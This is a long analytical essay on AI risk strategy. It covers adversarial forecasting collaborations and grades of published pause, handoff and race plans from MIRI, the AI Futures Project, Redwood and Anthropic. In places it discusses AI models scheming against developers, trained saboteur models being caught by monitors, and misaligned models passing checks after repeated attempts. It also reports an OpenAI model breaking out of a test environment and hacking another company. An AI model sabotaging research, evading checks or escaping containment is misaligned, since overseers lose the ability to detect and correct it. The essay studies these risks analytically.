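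The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

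The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

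Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, the lists mostly matched. This was a looser check than Caplan's, since nobody had to pass as an opponent and the researchers never asked participants directly whether the other group had understood them. In at least one mismatch, the sceptics often credited the concerned group with the argument that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, but the concerned group rarely listed it among its own best arguments.

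### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising, and about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened.

The researchers scored a crux by how far its answer should move someone on average. If C is the event and D is a standard measure of the distance between a person's new estimate and their present one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the value of the crux is

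P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if it doesn't).

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Her crux is whether AI will soon be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which she thinks is 35% likely. If it can, her estimate rises to 28%; if not, her estimate falls to 15.7%. Learning the answer would tell her about 2% of what she would learn from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen. That score is low, but it would have put her question among the concerned group's best.

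The table gives each group's median answers for six of the questions, all with a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
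| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Answering the first question would narrow the disagreement most, shrinking the gap in a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would occur if evaluators found no such abilities, because the concerned group would then become slightly less worried. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they thought this very unlikely.

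Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so answering that question would probably push the groups further apart.

The concerned group's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 9% when they considered a world that had managed an enforced pause, while the sceptics' estimate barely changed. But participants seem to have answered by imagining what else would be true of such a world. If countries could agree on a pause, they might well be handling AI sensibly in other ways too, so the fall is not an estimate of the effect of the pause itself.

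The sceptics barely changed their estimates, but this doesn't show that they were closed-minded. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because their possible future estimates have to average 0.1%. Short-term evidence was always likely to leave most of the gap between the camps in place.

The groups' views were closer about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

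Sceptics also listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Either approach can produce a low probability for the outcome it breaks into steps, and the same is true when assessing plans.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants which strategy they preferred, and a gap between their probability estimates may exaggerate their disagreement about policy. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with what it would take to prevent it, both probabilities are high enough to justify acting.

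### How the forecasts have held up

Most of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030 unless the event happens sooner, and even an early answer might settle little. The sceptics thought AI was twice as likely to solve one of the famous mathematical problems as the concerned group did, but by both groups' own answers, a solution would not change their risk estimates much. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%, compared with about 24% if AI solved none of the problems by 2030.

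Those answers may not be a good guide to how people will react, and people who can't predict their own reactions will have trouble naming their cruxes. Several concerned participants had said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but then lowered those estimates when politicians took an interest. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%.

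The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Comparing the average chances favours the experts too much, since anyone who gave every advance a 100% chance would have looked perfect. A fair score also has to count predicted advances that didn't happen.

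Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One early wave drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The first results, summarised in its *Introducing LEAP*, resembled those of 2023. Experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

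The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A 2025 forum post pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030. These quantities are different, because if everyone were certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", they would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected its report.

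The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's return in 2026 to the question about 2040 and its new dates for human-level AI. A later wave included a question about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. One of the 2023 cruxes was whether AI would out-forecast a team of superforecasters by 2030. When the institute published the panel's views on a similar question in February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but disputes like this are a good reason to agree beforehand on how to word the results.

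### A joint article by two rival teams

In July 2025, people from both sides of another dispute met at a workshop in Washington. Some had written *AI 2027*, which describes superintelligence arriving within a few years, and others had written *AI as Normal Technology*. They spent two days looking for something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find nothing. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

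The two teams agree that nobody has solved alignment and that it should not be the only defence against misaligned AI. They want companies to be open about safety measures, outside auditors to test AI systems, whistleblowers to have better protection and governments to hire more technical experts. They also agree that a company secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly would be a serious danger. Each team would probably have supported much of this anyway, but politicians have less excuse to wait for experts to agree when both teams say the same thing.

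Some of the other points are vaguer. All the authors believe that AI will be at least as important as the internet, which could mean anything from better search engines to the end of human control. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others as well as the best humans, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. They still disagree about whether it will. When the article came out, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect strong AGI any time soon, and thought that building it would require slow learning from the real world.

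The seventh point matters most for a gradual handoff. Its heading rules out letting AIs make important decisions or control critical systems, but the text underneath applies this only to current AIs. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* team might favour handing over such decisions once AIs had been rigorously shown to be safe. The point could therefore be signed both by someone who wants to give an AI the final say over nuclear weapons in 2040 and by someone who never wants to. None of the 11 points addresses whether anyone should slow AI down.

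The teams also left open how far good test scores translate into useful work, whether automating AI research would cause an explosion of progress, and whether people could control superhuman AI without aligning it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues one side of several of these questions at length. The teams said in the joint article that they were working together on measurements that could give an early sign of which future was coming.

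All the authors expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but their agreement does not make the forecast right.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Both projects ran into the difficulty that people who disagree enormously about 2100 can have similar expectations for the next few years, so what happens in those years won't settle their argument. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If it is, governments will have to choose a strategy before most of the 2023 questions close.

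It is also unclear whether the participants represent their camps. The institute picked people partly for being collaborative, which improves the conversations but makes the participants less typical of their camps. Opinions within each group varied so much that Rosenberg and colleagues doubted they had measured only two sets of views. In the joint article, neither team argued for a race to superintelligence. If a moderate supporter of racing and a moderate supporter of a pause reached an agreement, others in their camps might reject it.

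Neither project asked its participants to choose between a pause, a handoff and a race. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* calls for a public collaboration on the broader question of AI risk. One on strategy might do better, because many of the disputes concern things that people could test now.

### A one-year collaboration on strategy

Suppose organisations in each camp nominate three people, and all nine accept the same arbiter. They spend the first month on ideological Turing tests, then agree on three questions to answer by the end of 2027, each about a weak point in a different camp's plan.

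- **Pause:** The arbiter lists 200 large industrial sites, 20 of which are data centres whose owners have agreed to disguise them. Inspectors get satellite images and electricity records. Will they find at least 16 of the 20, with no more than ten false alarms?
- **Gradual handoff:** An outside team prepares 20 copies of an AI model and trains ten of them to sabotage alignment research subtly. Other AIs, with a few human supervisors, examine all 20 for a month. Will they catch at least nine saboteurs and wrongly accuse no more than one honest copy?
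- **Race to align:** Will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind hold back a finished model for at least three months during 2027 for safety reasons, without a legal order and with an outside auditor confirming the reason?

All three tests are imperfect. A government hiding a data centre would try harder than a paid volunteer. An AI that developed bad goals by itself might be harder to catch than one trained to misbehave. A company might delay a model for commercial reasons and call it safety, so the third question needs an auditor. Once the results are known, only the losing side will have a reason to raise these objections, so the participants should raise them before the tests begin and change the designs if they can.

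The camps should also write down how each answer would change their views. Here are some invented estimates of the chance that a halt would last ten years.

| | Pause supporter | Race supporter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Chance that the inspectors succeed | 70% | 30% | |
| Estimate if they succeed | 56% | 29% | 27 points |
| Estimate if they fail | 36% | 9% | 27 points |

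Each person's two possible estimates average out to their present one, as they should. The gap narrows with either result, because the person who is more surprised changes their estimate more. It would close by nearly a quarter, compared with about a twentieth for the best crux of 2023. Real participants might well give less helpful numbers. If the race supporter's estimate would stay at 15% even if the inspectors found all 20 sites, hidden data centres are not his real objection to a pause, and the group should look for another question before paying for the test.

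## What the published plans say about their own failures

A collaboration like that would take a year and need the consent of all three camps. In the meantime, anyone can read the camps' published plans and check how fairly each camp treats rival plans and how frankly it discusses the chance that its own plan will fail.

### Six tests

A document can get a yes, a partly or a no on each of these tests.

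1. Baseline. The authors state what will happen if nobody adopts their plan, and measure every plan they discuss against that. They get a partly if they measure only some plans that way.
2. Detail. They break rival plans down about as finely as their own, and look as hard for failures in their own. Doing one of these earns a partly.
3. Feasibility. They ask of every plan whether the people it depends on would carry it out, and how well it would go if they did. They get a partly if they ask but answer more generously for themselves.
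4. Proof. They demand equally strong evidence for every plan, or give a reason for demanding more of some and apply that reason to themselves as well. A reason they apply only to others earns a partly. Authors who never say how strong the evidence must be get a no.
5. Own failure. They publish the chance that their own plan will fail, in numbers or words, and name signs that would lead them to give it up. One of the two earns a partly, and a list of risks alone earns a no.
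6. Rivals. Supporters of the rival plans have accepted the authors' description of them. The authors get a partly if rivals commented on a draft, or if the authors asked for corrections.

### The grades

The table covers two documents from each camp. The pause documents are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The handoff documents are *AI 2040*, with its supplements and the project's later statements about it, and Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs. The racing documents are both from Anthropic. *Putting up Bumpers* is a post about catching and fixing misaligned models, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in February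 2026, sets out the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.

This sample was not chosen at random, and it is narrower than it looks. Both pause documents come from one institute and share two authors, Greenblatt worked on both handoff documents, and both racing documents come from one company. Two other racing documents are ungraded. One is OpenAI's original safety framework, which OpenAI has called obsolete. The other is Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, whose eight conditions come from a list by Michael Dickens, and grading a plan on a critic's summary would break the sixth test.

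The grades are judgments, and another reader of the same passages could reasonably move several of them by one step. A dash means the test doesn't suit the document. For example, a company's safety policy needn't compare world strategies, and an essay on how to hand over research needn't make the case for a treaty.

| Document | Baseline | Detail | Feasibility | Proof | Own failure | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
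| *An International Agreement* | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Redwood Research, deferring to AIs | Partly | — | — | — | Partly | — |
| Anthropic, bumpers | Yes | — | Partly | No | Partly | — |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Partly | — | Yes | Partly | Partly | — |

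Adding up the grades to declare a winner would be a mistake, because the tests aren't equally important and a document that barely mentions other plans has few chances to be unfair to them.

### Rating a halt as though it holds

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, sets up its comparison well. It rates all four scenarios on the same four dangers: losing control of AI, misuse, war, and getting stuck with a bad political order. One scenario, "Light-Touch", is close to the present arrangement, so it can act as a baseline. The paper gives about 15 pages each to a halt and to the halt's main rival, a US government project to build advanced AI first.

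A halt gets low risk ratings for loss of control, misuse and war, and a middling rating for a bad political order. No other scenario gets more than one low rating.

These ratings seem to describe a halt that lasts. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would be difficult to implement, and they rightly keep this out of the ratings, since whether a plan would be adopted is a different question from how well it would go. But a halt could also collapse after governments had adopted it, and the ratings should include that risk. If "low" means a 5% chance of losing control and "high" means 50%, a halt with a 30% chance of collapsing into a race rated "high" would have an overall risk of (0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 50%), or 18.5%. That might still be the lowest risk of the four, but it is well above the 5% defined as low.

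Barnett and Scher treat the US project more critically than a halt. Their summary of the project lists seven challenges it would have to overcome, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab. Their summary of a halt lists research questions instead, such as how to monitor computing power once the halt begins. Each could be rewritten as a challenge that the halt might fail to meet. Their diagram of how one scenario could lead to another also leaves out the failures, as they note in the caption.

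The low rating for war is the most doubtful of the three. MIRI's later draft treaty would allow members to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a country trying to build superintelligence. Enforcing a halt this way could start a war, though perhaps less easily than a race could.

### What each side has to prove

MIRI's *International Agreement* gets a no for detail because it describes its own plan much more fully than the alternatives. The treaty has a full legal text, a staged timetable and an appendix on finding chips, while each alternative gets a few paragraphs of objections. One alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research, which both of the other camps are counting on to some extent. MIRI doubts this mainly because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and may not be aligned or controllable themselves. Both are good reasons. But since the proposal has a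 section arguing that less demanding plans would not work, MIRI has some duty to describe those plans at their best, even if it doesn't need to include them in full.

By MIRI's standard, even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. MIRI points out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a fair reason to demand a lot from anyone who wants to build superintelligence, but it also applies to the treaty. MIRI never argues that the chance of extinction would be below 10% with the treaty in force. It expresses only optimism that strong verification and political will would stop rogue states. The chance may be well below 10%, in which case publishing an estimate would strengthen MIRI's case.

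*AI 2040* holds a shutdown to a standard that its own plan has trouble meeting. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his main objection to Plan S, the shutdown, is that it probably wouldn't last, but his team estimates that Plan A has only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good condition. He argues that a collapse of Plan A would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried it, because scientists would have learned more about AI and more people would be prepared for it. Much of that would also be true after a failed shutdown, although researchers would have learned less without stronger systems to study.

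He has two better arguments. Under Plan A, the open projects can speed up if governments suspect that a secret one is catching up, whereas a full shutdown leaves no open projects to speed up. Plan A also lets people enjoy most of AI's benefits in the meantime. Neither argument is about how long the plans last, and a supporter of Plan S can answer both directly.

None of the documents describes rival strategies in terms that the rivals have confirmed are fair. MIRI thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, both of the AI Futures Project, for comments on the treaty, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse it. Barnett and Scher write that earlier accounts of the rival scenarios were often vague, that they may have misrepresented some of them, and that they would welcome clarification. The AI Futures Project promised to answer critics when it released *AI 2040*. The November 2025 article signed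 by two opposing teams would pass this test, but it avoids discussing whether to slow AI down.

### Odds of failure, and signs for giving up

Of the plans compared here, only *AI 2040* has published both the odds that anyone will adopt its proposal, Plan A, and the odds that it will end badly if they do. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they mistakenly believe to be safe, probably in the first few years, before they have much experience. *AI 2040* has a branch of its story in which this happens. He thinks the next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

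He has also said what would change his mind. If he became convinced that governments could make stable deals lasting decades, he would favour something much closer to a shutdown. If a ten-year slowdown turned out to require simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world, he would want a faster plan. The yes is slightly generous, because he gives these conditions without saying what evidence would show that either had been met, and nobody can observe whether a deal lasts for decades before choosing it.

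By July 2026 the project's team had run about 100 tabletop exercises, about ten of which began with the US and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. Those ten went much better on average than the others, but Kokotajlo described several that didn't. In roughly two of them, a slowdown without research transparency produced little progress on alignment. At least one of these used a cruder version of the plan, which limited computing power without letting anyone see how companies used it. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

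Kokotajlo deserves credit for volunteering these stories. Comparing the two kinds of game still requires care, because the games that went better began with an agreement in principle, and he thinks any major deal with China is unlikely.

MIRI's treaty gets a no because the main text gives no estimate of the chance that the plan fails, and no sign that would persuade MIRI to abandon it. MIRI is nonetheless frank about the treaty's drawbacks. It says that the treaty would give up useful AI, open some paths to authoritarian rule, surrender America's lead, risk leaking secrets and hurt industry and financial markets. It also says that the treaty could fail because of countries that never join or secret projects in countries that do, and admits that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. It describes what might justify ending the halt, such as a field of alignment research with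 a record of success over many years, but those are signs that the plan has worked.

MIRI writes at one point that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. It doesn't say how they should choose, or what they would need to know.

The signatories could check whether the treaty's research ban was working by measuring how fast AI methods improved under it. The treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored buildings. MIRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, because 3^2.5 is about 16. MIRI gives this trend as a reason for restricting research as well as chips. If the restrictions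 only halved the pace, reaching that point would take five years. The signatories could agree beforehand on a rate of improvement that would show the ban was failing, which would give them a few years' warning.

In an essay, Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that AIs will manage the risks successfully at more than 90%, with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. This figure is easy to misuse because it assumes a good start. Redwood mostly sets aside the possibility that the first AIs are scheming, meaning that they secretly work against their developers, and says that avoiding this is a large part of the difficulty.

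To get the overall chance that a handoff ends well, a reader has to multiply the 90% by the chance that the first AIs are not scheming and the chance that they are otherwise good enough for the job. If each of those chances were 70%, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 44%. The 70% figures are invented, but quoting the 90% alone in effect sets both of them to 100%. Redwood doesn't quote the 90% alone, and it warns that handing over in a rush poses huge risks.

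It also considers what would follow if AIs could not reliably make their successors more trustworthy. Developers could then hand over only other kinds of work, and would need a different way to finish, such as a pause of several decades while humans did the research. But Redwood expects it to be hard to test whether AIs are good enough at making their successors more trustworthy, so developers might not notice in time that they needed this alternative.

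### How many attempts are too many

Anthropic's bumpers post is named after the barriers that keep children's bowling balls out of the gutter. In its plan, developers train a model as well as they can, then check it for misalignment with half a dozen or so methods, including studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They release the model when the warning signs stop, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

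The plan depends on two hypotheses: that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model without warning signs is very likely to be aligned. The post acknowledges that the second could fail. Each new attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass the same checks, so a developer who tries often enough may select a model that is good at evading them.

The number of attempts developers need before a model passes their checks is therefore itself evidence about whether that model is aligned. Suppose that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 1% of the time. If one attempt in five produces an aligned model, developers will need about five attempts on average, and a model that passes has about a 4% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, developers with the same checks will need about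 50 attempts, and a model that passes has about a 50% chance of being misaligned.

| Share of attempts that are aligned | Average attempts before a model passes | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

A developer whose model passes on the fiftieth attempt should be much less reassured than one whose model passes on the fifth. The post tells developers to change plans if they keep failing in consistent ways, and to explain why alignment looks intractable, so it rates "partly" on addressing its own failure. But it sets no limit on the number of attempts. It suggests that excellent checks might stay reliable over thousands of attempts, while with only two or three checks, a misaligned model could pass by chance after a handful.

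The post gets a no for proof because it doesn't specify how confident a developer should be before releasing a model. It argues only that building these checks is a quicker way to reach whatever confidence is required than developing a deeper theory of alignment. That could be true even if neither approach can reach a safe level in time. The post also cites as reassuring that essentially no naturally occurring misalignment has been seen that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But misalignment that no test could catch would also be missing from that record.

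According to the post, the method's two hypotheses apply to systems with roughly the abilities of human experts and are likely to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. The hope is that by then, earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research. The post also concedes that alignment may be very slow and expensive, in which case rivals and regulators would have to allow developers as much time as they need. A supporter of a pause could agree and ask how Anthropic expects to get that time.

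### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of AI ability. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to have stronger protections against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

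The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to carry out the industry-wide recommendations alone. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that parts of the old policy had worked. The company had built better filters against weapons-related requests because of it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments in California, New York and the EU had since begun to require such frameworks.

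Three things had gone wrong. First, the thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

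Second, governments had been slow to act and had turned to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND, for example, has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, and it deserves some credit for rejecting that option. The policy gets a yes for feasibility because Anthropic is as frank about the limits of its own safeguards as about how unlikely collective action is.

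Ambiguous results are a problem for every camp. A rule for stopping is useful only if people can tell when it applies, and the same is true of a rule for restarting. Under a treaty that lifts a halt once there is consensus that alignment methods work, the results could also stay ambiguous for a long time.

The policy itself argues more generally that if one developer paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

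MIRI and Anthropic agree that a unilateral pause would gain little. In its draft treaty, MIRI estimates that a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The two organisations disagree about what a careful developer should do until there is something better. MIRI concludes that a halt has to be global, while Anthropic concludes that it should keep building as it argues for industry-wide rules.

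Neither has estimated how much the risk would change if Anthropic alone stopped. That depends partly on how much useful safety work the company does at the frontier, which its argument includes, and on how much its progress pushes competitors to hurry, which its argument leaves out. Anthropic treats the speed of the race as outside its control, though it is one of the few companies that set that speed. This is why the entry under "baseline" is "partly".

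### Rules that wait for competitors

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The working definition is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

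The most dangerous situation probably falls between these two. Suppose two companies are level, both have adopted this policy, and neither can show that its model is safe. The first commitment doesn't apply because neither company has a lead, and the second doesn't apply because neither has a competitor with strong safety measures. Each can then continue without breaking its commitments, giving the other as its reason.

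Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's updated framework that said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, its policy requires it to publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. These steps make the decision more visible but don't prevent it. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

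The company has revised the policy several times since February. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which Anthropic (2026) says was always the case. That freedom is much less useful to other people than a promise to pause, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on Anthropic to use it. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The latest version on Anthropic's (2026) list, as updated on 2 December, was 3.4, which took effect in July.

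Anthropic did use that freedom at the end of November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied by January. Reporters differed on what was being delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz described a delay in training the next one. These would have quite different effects, since a company that delays only a release can keep using and improving the model internally.

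The delay is evidence against the view that a company in a race will never stop unless someone forces it to. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping were expensive. Six weeks is short, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. The company also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so the delay may have helped its reputation.

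OpenAI had stopped some of its work earlier in the year, after one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

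OpenAI now says it will press for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop. If those standards specified warning signs in advance and applied to every developer, two companies would no longer each be waiting for the other. In the pause TechSpot describes, the warning sign was a break-in that had already happened.

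## How the rival camps criticise one another's plans

Double standards are easier to see in critiques than in proposals, because critics have to say what is wrong with somebody else's plan, while people proposing a plan can pass over its rivals in a few lines. For critiques, most of the six tests amount to checking whether the same objection would also defeat the critic's own option. If it would, the objection may still be true, but it is no reason to prefer the critic's option.

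### The 2023 debate on pausing

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI, where Belrose made her argument about the burden of proof. In his overview, *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander observes that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible or whether it would help.

One participant wanted a conditional pause, in which developers would stop only if a model crossed a threshold in standard tests, for example by completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself with 80% reliability. They would resume once they could show that the danger would not arise. The participant opposed an immediate pause because less careful developers would catch up during it and AI might leap ahead when it ended.

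The participant acknowledged that both objections also apply to a conditional pause, but reasonably argued that they would matter less because a later pause would have wider support and be easier to enforce. The proposal's weak point was its reliance on tests. The participant thought that a low threshold would leave only a tiny risk of stopping too late, but Anthropic has since found its own thresholds much harder to apply than it expected.

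Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave his view soon afterwards and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He wrote that if everyone had shared his opinions, the world would have paused AI development at once, including work on chips and algorithms. He was much less sure about a partial pause, partly because researchers might move to countries without one. A ban only on large training runs would let chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If enforcement was weak, careful people might stop while careless ones raced ahead.

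Karnofsky then said that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement, but that one imposed by executive order, with patchy enforcement and likely to end under the next president, would be bad. Few critics of a pause have been as specific about which partial pauses they would accept.

Karnofsky put more hope in scaling policies, in which companies promise to pause under stated conditions. But these voluntary promises also depend on companies keeping their word. Karnofsky partly recognised this, writing that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should end up stricter. He did not discuss what would happen if a company withdrew its promise, as Anthropic did in 2026.

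David Manheim, who wrote the debate's opening essay, complained that critics were attacking the six-month pause on training the largest models that the Future of Life Institute had called for that March. He said that, with one partial exception, nobody in the debate had that kind of pause in mind. He wanted a pause that would begin in about two years, leave existing systems alone and last until there was a treaty.

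Manheim's complaint was justified, but his own side had contributed to the confusion. Holly Elmore, another supporter of a pause, had argued that "Pause AI" was a simple demand that would be hard to misinterpret in a harmful way. The participants in the debate couldn't agree on what it meant, which is good evidence against her claim. Manheim also argued that governments should start at once because climate treaties take a decade or more to negotiate. That is a good reason to start early, but also an equally good reason to doubt that a treaty would be ready before dangerous AI.

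### Reviews of a book about extinction

By 2025, the pause camp had a specific proposal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a treaty under which nobody could run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Governments would also restrict research and be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

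The philosopher William MacAskill raised three objections to the treaty in one sentence of a short review. He thought it was extremely unlikely to happen. He also thought it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, because stopping the leaders would let others catch up and leave more competitors when the race resumed. His third objection was that it distracted people from technical and governance work they could already be doing.

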